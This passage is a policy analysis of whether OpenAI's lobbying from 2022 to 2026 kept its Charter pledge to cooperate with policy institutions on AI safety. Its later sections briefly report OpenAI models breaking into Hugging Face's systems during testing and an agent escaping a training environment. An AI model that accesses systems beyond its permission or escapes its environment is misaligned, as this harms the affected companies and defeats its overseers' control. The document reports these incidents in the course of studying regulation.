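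OpenAI is clearly responsible for the subpoenas, which its lawyers issued on its behalf. It is also responsible for the coalition, since it provided all the money and its lawyers founded the committee. Lehane's reason for avoiding super PACs supports this, because if OpenAI limits its political spending to what it can control, it can't disown a committee it chose to fund.

Brockman's $25 million gift was not an act of OpenAI under this rule. He gave the money because he believed it served the company's mission, but that doesn't show that the company authorised the gift. Lehane's actions are easier to attribute to OpenAI because political strategy is his job. When he discusses a new political group with another firm's head of government affairs, he is presumably working. If so, OpenAI helped Leading the Future get started and should say so. That still wouldn't make it responsible for every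 later advertisement or fake account, just as a law firm that sets up a charity isn't responsible for the charity's leaflets. Evidence that Lehane had helped choose targets or approve tactics after the launch would change this.

One objection is that the rule makes evasion easy. OpenAI's president, unlike most companies' presidents, can spend $25 million on politics, and OpenAI could benefit from the fear the money created while denying any part in it. The press often treated the group as OpenAI's. In March, Axios described it as "affiliated with OpenAI" and called the winning candidates it had backed "pro-OpenAI lawmakers". A legislator weighing a safety bill might well have made the same connection.

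A broader rule that counted staff donations as the company's would cause worse problems. In July 2026 OpenAI employees said they would put more than $200,000 into the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future, so under that rule OpenAI would have been funding both sides. If the rule counted only the donations of top executives, on the grounds that they set the company's direction, OpenAI would have to police its leaders' private politics, and it isn't clear that a promise to cooperate with policy institutions requires that.

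It is fairer to hold OpenAI responsible for correcting a false impression that it knows about and gains from. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. OpenAI told staff and CNN in February 2026 that the company itself wasn't donating, but it took until June to publish an explicit statement that the group didn't speak for it. By then the primary season was well under way. That is a long delay for a company that had promised to cooperate actively, although Brockman had said from early on that the money was his own.

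OpenAI and the super PAC also wanted somewhat different things by then. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts Lehane's "reverse federalism", which meant getting states to pass similar safety laws, with the super PAC's campaign to override state laws. Stan thinks the two strategies are compatible because both would let the industry influence the wording. They could be, since OpenAI also wanted a national standard eventually. But the super PAC attacked a co-author of the RAISE Act in the same month that OpenAI's policy agenda endorsed the law. A group under OpenAI's control would have had little reason to do that, so the attack is some evidence that the company didn't direct the super PAC.

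The rule will soon apply to another case. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group plans to start working in 2027 with local politicians in states such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio to set standards for data centres and try to prevent bans on building them. If OpenAI's backing includes money, the company will share responsibility for whether those politicians know who is funding the group.

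## If it promised support for binding rules, did the lobbying of 2022 to 2025 break it?

If the Charter promised support for binding rules, what OpenAI lobbied for matters more than how it lobbied. OpenAI would break that promise by opposing an enforceable safety rule without backing a comparable one, even if it did so in a signed and truthful letter. By that standard, OpenAI kept its promise in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system, and mostly broke it afterwards.

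### Why the pledge might require binding rules

The argument for this reading starts with OpenAI's fear, stated in the Charter, of a race without precautions. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a careful developer can't easily stop such a race alone, because it may lose the advantage of being first.

OpenAI's own remedy, the stop-and-assist clause, would help only in a narrow case. Suppose OpenAI and four other companies are within a year of AGI. If OpenAI stops competing with one of them and starts helping it, the other three are still racing. A voluntary agreement among all five would be better, but any of them could leave when it saw an advantage, and a sixth company could refuse to join. An enforced law avoids both problems because it applies to companies whether or not they agree to it.

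Companies can't pass laws, so if ending the race takes one, OpenAI has to work with the institutions that can. A company that fights their attempts to pass such a law is not cooperating with them on that problem, even if it does so politely.

The argument is weakest in claiming that only a law would work. Companies that trusted each other enough might cooperate without one, though trust is harder to build among more competitors.

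OpenAI could object that it promised to cooperate but did not specify how. Shared research, testing agreements and voluntary standards are ways of working with policy institutions on safety. A company may honestly believe they work better than a statute in a field that changes every few months.

That is right about the wording, but the binding-rules reading leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom in how it keeps the pledge. It doesn't have to draft bills or welcome every bill that others draft. It may prefer testing agreements, but on this reading it may not use them as a reason to get rid of an enforceable rule.

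Altman (2023) also weakened the objection in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he restated the Charter's commitment to "cooperating with other research and policy institutions" and later called regulation of AI "essential". He didn't say that the commitment required regulation, and a statement from 2023 can't settle what OpenAI meant in 2018. But a senator who read both passages could reasonably have expected OpenAI's cooperation to include support for rules.

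### Three reasons to oppose a bill

A company may oppose a safety bill because it thinks the bill is badly written, wants a different level of government to act, or does not want a rule at all. Its public letter could look much the same in each case, so its motives are easier to judge from what it proposes instead. A company that objects to the drafting can usually suggest a better version of a specific provision. A company that prefers federal law should be asking Congress for similar duties. A company that offers only voluntary measures wherever the question comes up is opposing rules in general.

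According to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Altman and the other witnesses that many industries claim to favour rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule. He added that the witnesses' own willingness to take part seemed genuine.

Under the test for breach, OpenAI may criticise a bill's drafting or prefer federal law if it makes a serious effort to get a comparable rule adopted. Cost alone did not excuse opposing a binding rule from 2022 to 2025, because OpenAI's operating agreement still ranked the Charter's principles above profit.

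### The EU AI Act, 2022

The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, legislators were considering whether to apply the "high risk" label to general-purpose systems, including OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and its image generator Dall-E 2. Developers of systems with that label would have faced strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

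OpenAI argued against this in private, according to documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Three employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses.

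OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check. And it wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

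Instead of the amendment, OpenAI pointed to another part of the Act, which would require companies to label AI-generated content and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. For general-purpose systems as a whole, it described its own safeguards, which it called "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed this up as "trust us to self-regulate". A Commission source said OpenAI had not explained at the June meeting what good regulation would look like.

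The European Parliament approved its version of the Act in June 2023, before final negotiations. That version left out the amendment and did not label all general-purpose systems high-risk. It would have required developers of "foundation models", meaning powerful general systems, to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category for these models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had wanted similar changes, so OpenAI was probably not the only cause of them.

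In most of this lobbying, OpenAI opposed particular provisions it thought were badly drafted and said how it would change them. Faster safety updates might have made people safer. Job descriptions and exam questions also have little to do with the dangers OpenAI named in the Charter.

OpenAI's effort to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category is harder to defend. Those systems were its route to AGI, and in 2022 it offered no other enforceable rule for them as a class, so it fails the test on that point. Its later support for the foundation-model category partly makes up for this, because that category's duties were lighter but would still be legally binding. OpenAI told TIME that European policy-makers had asked for its comments, which is a good defence if the pledge promised only engagement, but not if it promised support for binding rules.

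### The licensing proposal, May 2023

Altman asked the US Senate to regulate OpenAI in the same month that he suggested, then denied, that the company might leave Europe over the AI Act. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

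Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the risk of being put out of business would give companies an incentive to behave well. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied. He said the amount of computing power behind a model would be the easiest threshold for requiring a license, but he would prefer one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from licensing.

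The proposal had limits. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems closer to AGI, not for then-current models, so OpenAI would not have needed one immediately. He was also softer in his written testimony, where he said the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements". A register of models would be a much weaker rule than a licence that an agency could revoke.

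Even so, this is the kind of conduct the pledge would require if it promised support for binding rules. Altman wanted an authority with power over OpenAI and its main competitors to address the dangers OpenAI had named. He went further than IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, who didn't think a new agency was necessary. Senator Josh Hawley warned that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and an established developer might well benefit from a licence that newcomers struggled to get. But a company can keep a promise for selfish reasons, and the exemption Altman proposed for smaller developers eased this worry.

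The later record is a problem for Altman. In August 2024, OpenAI listed the federal AI bills it had endorsed and described none of them as creating a licence. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" and reported that Altman and three other executives had urged a hands-off approach.

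Altman's 2023 testimony didn't breach the pledge, since he was asking for a rule. But one proposal that OpenAI later stopped promoting can't excuse its opposition to other rules. The testimony is more useful as a standard to compare OpenAI's lobbying against, because Altman told Congress what he thought a federal rule for the most powerful models should contain.

### California's SB 1047, August 2024

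In 2024 California came close to enacting part of what Altman had described. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, assess whether a model could cause critical harm (by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example) and be able to shut the model down. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers to the state's attorney general, who would have helped enforce the law. It was milder than Altman's proposal because it did not require developers to have a licence.

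A week before the State Assembly voted, OpenAI asked Wiener to leave the matter to the federal government. In its letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Jason Kwon argued that weapons risks were a national security issue. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise and could deal with other countries, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken both the agencies and themselves. He thought that differing state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. He did see a role for states on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

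Some of Kwon's argument is persuasive. A state attorney general doesn't normally have access to classified intelligence about biological weapons, and a federal law would protect people in every state. His position was also common among politicians with no stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

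Senator Scott Wiener's office published his reply the same day, as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was a slight exaggeration, since Kwon had objected to state bodies enforcing it, but Kwon didn't dispute the bill's duties or suggest any change to them. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the subject, but it hadn't, and he doubted that it would. He said that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress, and that companies couldn't escape the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state.

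Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, were harsher in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that the federal efforts OpenAI cited were "not a substitute for SB 1047, and OpenAI knows as much", and that if Congress ever passed a serious law, it could override California's. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it strongly disagreed with their description of its position.

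The central question in the dispute is whether OpenAI was backing a comparable federal bill. Kwon wrote that members of Congress had introduced several bills to regulate the most advanced models, and he named three that OpenAI supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the NSF AI Education Act would train more people to use AI. He didn't say that any of them would impose requirements on developers. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, but the parts he said OpenAI had signed up to were voluntary.

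Suppose a developer's tests showed that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and it released the model anyway after telling the public it was safe. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued the developer once the release caused harm or an imminent threat. The three federal bills, as OpenAI described them, would have strengthened a testing institute, better equipped researchers and expanded AI education, but they would have given the government no new power over the developer. Congress may have been considering a stricter bill at the time, but if so, OpenAI didn't mention it in the letter where it would have helped its case most.

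OpenAI's best defence is that standards have to come before laws, and that the Safety Institute was the place to develop them. Clark described much the same sequence to Congress in 2018, when he said shared norms could become templates for legislation. But Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI and its competitors had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill OpenAI opposed would therefore have made existing norms compulsory.

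In his letter, Kwon presented OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as a preference for federal over state regulation. A company with that preference should have been asking Congress for duties like those in SB 1047, and Kwon did not ask for them. If the Charter promised support for binding rules, opposing the bill without making that request broke the promise.

It's unclear whether the letter changed the outcome. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it in September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size rather than by how risky their uses were, which was not OpenAI's argument. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the veto left developers without binding restrictions from any US policy-maker.

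### The White House submission, March 2025

Six months later, OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from state laws of this type. The Trump administration had invited suggestions for the AI Action Plan it was preparing. Lehane (2025) complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and proposed that companies share with the federal government what they learned about their models in return for relief from state rules.

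The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. It would test models at secure federal sites, help develop technical standards and give companies classified information about threats. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that did would have an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of advanced models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the states.

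OpenAI might reply that the scheme was less voluntary than it sounded, because a company that refused federal testing would remain subject to state laws, which would push companies to take part. That design would have been reasonable if strict state laws had been in force, but SB 1047 had been vetoed and SB 53 had not yet passed. A company that took part would also have won its exemption without facing any stated penalty for a bad test result. Elsewhere in the document, Lehane listed being "held accountable" for breaking safety standards among OpenAI's principles, but the scheme had no way to do that.

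OpenAI proposed less than the company in the invented audit bill example, which backed a federal law that had no fines but would have required developers to check their own models. OpenAI's request also differed from a normal preference for federal law, because the federal government would have displaced state duties without imposing any of its own. Of the five cases, this comes closest to opposing any rule, and it is the clearest breach. OpenAI may have proposed this because it was addressing an administration that disliked regulation, but Altman had asked a divided Congress for licences two years earlier.

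State legislatures continued to regulate AI. Senator Scott Wiener's office later noted that California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025 and Illinois followed in 2026.

### The letter to Governor Newsom, August 2025

SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote after the veto, was narrower than SB 1047. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, it required the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. These ideas came from a group of experts Newsom had convened. The legislature was still considering the bill when OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025.

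Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, suggested that California treat a developer as complying with its rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had recently committed itself to both. Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name. He also wanted to exempt smaller developers and start-ups from rules that larger companies could more easily afford to follow.

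OpenAI's concern about duplication was reasonable. If a company already publishes a safety framework for European regulators, making it write a slightly different one for California might use staff time without protecting anyone. Lehane was also right that a state can't easily run tests that require classified information. But SB 53 mostly required companies to publish and report information, and a confidential federal test of a model doesn't accomplish either.

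The two routes Lehane offered were very different. A developer that signed the EU code would at least answer to an authority with legal powers, although Californians would depend on officials in Brussels to use them. An agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and he didn't say that it would have to include publication, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. Either route would be enough, so a developer could choose the weaker one. He wrote that companies should count as compliant when they "sign onto" a framework or "enter into" an agreement. Read literally, that wording would treat a developer as compliant even if it signed and then broke its commitments.

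In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal a strategic attempt to weaken bills like SB 53. Kwon's later statement that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 is accurate in the sense that Lehane did not ask for a veto. But the test for breach covers weakening a rule as well as defeating it, and this exemption could have removed most of the bill's effect on the companies it was written for.

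The letter is hard to classify. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines, which suggests it preferred that another level of government act. But the only legally binding alternative in the letter was European. If Lehane had offered only the EU code and required companies to follow it, OpenAI could probably have passed the test. With the CAISI route included, OpenAI probably fails, though by less than in March because part of what it offered was enforceable.

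The legislature passed SB 53 in September, including its duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers, and Newsom signed it. OpenAI later endorsed the law, and by August 2026 it was asking California for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Does competition with China change the verdict?

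In all its submissions of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI warned that state laws could help China. The argument for the binding-rules reading is also an argument against state laws. If a race ends only when a rule binds every competitor, a Californian law can't end it, because Chinese developers can ignore it. Lehane told the White House that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". A law that slowed only American companies might make the race closer and leave even less time for precautions.

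This is a serious reason to worry about some safety laws, particularly those that would delay model releases. It is much less convincing against SB 53, since publishing a safety protocol takes little time. The race OpenAI described in the Charter could also happen among American companies. SB 1047 would have applied to both OpenAI and its main domestic competitors, so it could have eased the pressure they put on one another, even if the pressure from China remained.

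The argument also applies to federal law, including the licences Altman wanted in 2023. He answered it then by telling the Senate that the United States should act first and could use its influence over the supply of AI chips to bring other countries into a common system, as governments had done for nuclear energy with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Competition with China doesn't explain why federal testing at home should be optional. If OpenAI had come to think by 2025 that this competition made unilateral rules too dangerous, it could have pressed for an international agreement alongside a federal law.

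## Did OpenAI's support for mandatory rules in 2026 keep that promise?

In 2026 OpenAI began asking for the kind of law it had resisted in 2024 and 2025. It backed safety laws in three states, proposed a mandatory federal regime and, in September, urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned. If the Charter promised support for binding rules, most of this counts as keeping the promise. But nearly everything OpenAI supported would require it to test, publish and report. Its most detailed proposal, a federal blueprint from June, would not let the government stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

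### State laws and reverse federalism

Under OpenAI's new approach, reverse federalism, states pass similar AI safety laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then writes into federal law. This was a large change from 2024, when Kwon asked Senator Wiener to leave AI safety risks to the federal government.

The approach is modeled on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) explained that California set the basic duties of disclosure, New York showed that a second state could adopt much the same law, and Illinois added independent audits of companies' key disclosures. In its June agenda, OpenAI also listed whistleblower protection among the features it supported.

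California and New York had passed their laws the year before, so OpenAI gave up little by praising them in 2026. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence because the bill was still pending. Encode's Nathan Calvin was pleasantly surprised by that support, and his reaction is more convincing than OpenAI's own account because the subpoena had given him good reason to be suspicious of the company. OpenAI has since supported audits in a bill that Massachusetts is considering.

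Press reports in spring 2026 said that OpenAI also supported SB 3444, another Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability. If the reports were right, OpenAI supported both stricter duties and lighter penalties for developers in the same state within months. Weakening liability law without a comparable replacement would fail the binding-rules test. In June OpenAI took a different position, writing that liability law should not provide "blanket safe harbors". That wording would still allow a narrower shield, such as one for developers that pass an audit.

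In the July post, Lehane also asked states to keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warned against "policy creep" and "mission creep". He wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. This general warning doesn't break the promise, because it isn't an attempt to defeat a particular rule. But a state legislator who wanted to let a regulator halt a release would have known in July that OpenAI was likely to object.

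### What the June blueprint would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the company's fullest account of what it wants Congress to impose. The proposal would require OpenAI to evaluate its most capable models for severe risks, put safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. OpenAI would have to publish its safety framework and its reports on these risks. It would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report critical incidents involving deployed models, secure its unreleased model weights and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the company.

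Companies that broke these duties would face "enforceable consequences". OpenAI did not suggest any amounts, or say which authority would impose them.

In the blueprint, OpenAI called for compulsory federal evaluation and rejected blanket protection from liability. Both positions reversed parts of its March 2025 proposal to the White House that had helped make that proposal the company's clearest breach of the pledge.

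Under the rules OpenAI supported, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release once it had enough staff and expertise, but its role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur sabotage a water plant, and recommended two more months of work on safeguards, the developer could still release the model immediately. It would have to publish the finding and its response, and might face a lawsuit if somebody used the model in an attack. The release might also breach the developer's duty to "implement appropriate safeguards", but OpenAI didn't specify who would decide what is appropriate. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the journalist Shakeel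 Hashim, who also found it unclear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to deploy.

OpenAI had practical reasons for withholding a veto from CAISI. It wanted the agency to build up expertise and credibility before taking on new powers, and preferred several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". An agency with a veto and too few staff might delay harmless models for months, or approve everything to clear its backlog. But these reasons support phasing in a veto more than ruling one out, and OpenAI had already proposed phasing in the evaluations. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision on each release to the lab that profits from it.

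Anthropic went further eight days later, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that borrows the blueprint's title. Anthropic proposed that government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The binding-rules test doesn't require a veto, and the blueprint probably passes it if "enforceable consequences" means serious penalties. The blueprint is weaker than the licensing system Altman proposed in 2023, but it would apply to the most capable models as soon as CAISI was ready, rather than only once systems were closer to AGI.

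### Does support tied to preemption count?

Once a federal framework is in place, OpenAI wants Congress to override some of the state laws the company endorsed. Preempting laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" would override at least the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still legislate on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

This alone does not cancel OpenAI's support. Unlike the federal bill in the invented audit example, OpenAI's plan includes audits and penalties. If Congress copied the duties in the three state laws, Californians would lose little, and people in states without such a law would gain a good deal.

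Federal preemption could undermine this if it takes effect before federal audits begin. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that preemption applies as soon as Congress enacts it, while much of the federal regime depends on things that don't exist yet, including agreed ways of measuring loss of control and certified assessors. If Congress passed the framework in March 2027, preempting state law that day, and federal audits couldn't begin until 2029, Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audit requirement and nobody would have to hire an auditor for two years.

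The institute exaggerates when it says OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the methods and institutions behind the other duties. OpenAI gives preemption about a sentence and CAISI several pages. But the gap is real, and "in place" could mean either that the framework has become law or that it works. OpenAI could settle the question by asking Congress to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

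A harder problem is that OpenAI wants Congress to forbid states to add to federal rules, rather than set a minimum that states can exceed. The case for this is that the strictest state would otherwise in effect set the rules for everyone. But Congress moves slowly, and if a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing for three years, no state could step in. OpenAI isn't breaking its promise by opposing state rules that nobody has written, but the federal law it gets would need to be strong enough to justify giving up the states' power to improve on it.

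A bipartisan draft bill released two days after the blueprint shows what Congress might offer in return. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording may be broader than OpenAI's, because a state law can target development without addressing catastrophic risk. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July Lehane called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support", but did not say whether he meant the duties, the preemption or both.

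### Hugging Face and the request to California

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was one of several such cases that summer. Shah (2026) writes in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that models from OpenAI and other developers accessed external systems during testing, and that this prompted calls for tighter regulation.

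The break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's own blueprint. In June, OpenAI had proposed requiring companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. That requirement probably wouldn't have covered a model that attacked another company while its developer was still testing it.

In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. Lehane (2026) later described the rule OpenAI had advocated there in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A developer would have to give affected parties prompt written notice if, during development or evaluation, its model bypassed their security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed their protected systems or confidential information. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face in writing, but not to tell the public. It would not have covered failed attacks.

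This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI was keeping the promise. A year earlier it had asked Governor Newsom for a way around duties like those in SB 53, and now it wanted to add a duty that addressed a fault in its own models. The incident no doubt required some response, but OpenAI asked for a legal duty when it could have just published a blog post.

### The September call

On 9 September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", meaning duties that depend on what a model can do. Much of his proposal came from the June blueprint. He added that the law should require developers to show that their safeguards work and to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent. He also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. This went beyond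 the blueprint, though he did not propose a level for the bars or a penalty for crossing them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that OpenAI had also asked for mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment. Lehane had not asked Congress for that. He described a gate that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, which had to pass it before "broader internal deployment", a stage short of public release. The mistake matters because a gate is the only item on The Next Web's list that would directly hold a model back, and OpenAI can remove a gate it built for itself.

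Lehane endorsed four California bills in the same post, but going by his descriptions only one of them would put new duties on OpenAI.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | AI auditors |
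| AB 1864 | Require screening of gene-synthesis orders to federal standards | Gene-synthesis providers and makers of benchtop equipment |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls | Companies with companion chatbots |

The bill that would bind OpenAI is about children's use of chatbots, which is not closely related to the dangers in the Charter. The other three are closer to those dangers but mostly bind other people. They are still useful, because an audit requirement does little without competent auditors, and screening DNA orders could stop an attacker who had help from an AI model. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could only influence Governor Newsom. The Next Web reported that he signed two of them that month.

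SB 813 also marks a change from July, when Lehane wanted federal experts to do the technical reviews. In September he still preferred that, but wrote that California could set rules for assessors while Congress failed to act. He also wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

### The search for a federal bill

On 9 September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he named no federal bill. Six days later, at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, he supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require the largest developers to submit to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had asked for such a mandate in general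 terms in June, but this was the first one it had supported in an actual bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had introduced the bill in July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. The sponsors also wanted national standards in place of differing state ones.

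Supporting parts of a bill is less than endorsing it. OpenAI endorsed three milder federal bills in 2024, but as of early December 2026, it did not appear to have endorsed any binding federal safety bill as a whole.

OpenAI did take part in the negotiations. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that it was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. But a company risks little by asking for a strict law that can't pass, and two days later *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

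OpenAI kept pursuing the matter, which somewhat weakens that suspicion. It published proposals for international standards on 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and prepared a new campaign for the weeks after the election. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits". These would be mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, intended to keep people in control, and OpenAI would press Congress harder for them. The campaign also included an effort to rename data centres "AI compute campuses", and was partly meant to improve relations with a less friendly Washington.

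On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a lab show it has enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower scores are better. The score tracks general ability but doesn't measure whether a model would deceive its developers. OpenAI would set the first threshold based on whether people can still monitor what models do.

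As it stands, this proposal does not bind OpenAI to anything. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They were also addressing other labs, any of which could refuse. That is a weakness, as OpenAI's own experience shows. It said that in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A law could have imposed the same burden on its competitors.

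By December 2026, members of Congress were writing bills stricter than OpenAI's blueprint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Could the government block a model? | Would it override stronger state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | CAISI and certified assessors | No | Yes, on the same frontier risks |
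| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, and release would need approval | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | No |

The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to have human oversight of AI research. If OpenAI wants mandatory limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, it could support this draft or help improve it.

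The revised FRONTIER Act will be a more direct test, because OpenAI has already supported its audits. If OpenAI keeps supporting the bill now that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, then its support for federal rules never depended on preemption. If it lobbies to remove the agency's power to block releases and offers the June blueprint as an alternative, it will fail the binding-rules test, because an agency that can only make recommendations is not comparable to one that can forbid a release.

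### Rules that OpenAI already meets

The Next Web argued that a well-resourced lab already does everything OpenAI asked Congress to require. If those practices became law, compliance would be easy for OpenAI but expensive for a smaller company, which might have to build a department to handle it. Stan's broader criticism was that OpenAI works with the states at one moment and Congress at another, but "who holds the pen" stays the same.

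The point about smaller companies is weak. Lehane asked for requirements on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, and wanted to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. A badly drafted law could still cover them, but OpenAI did not ask for that.

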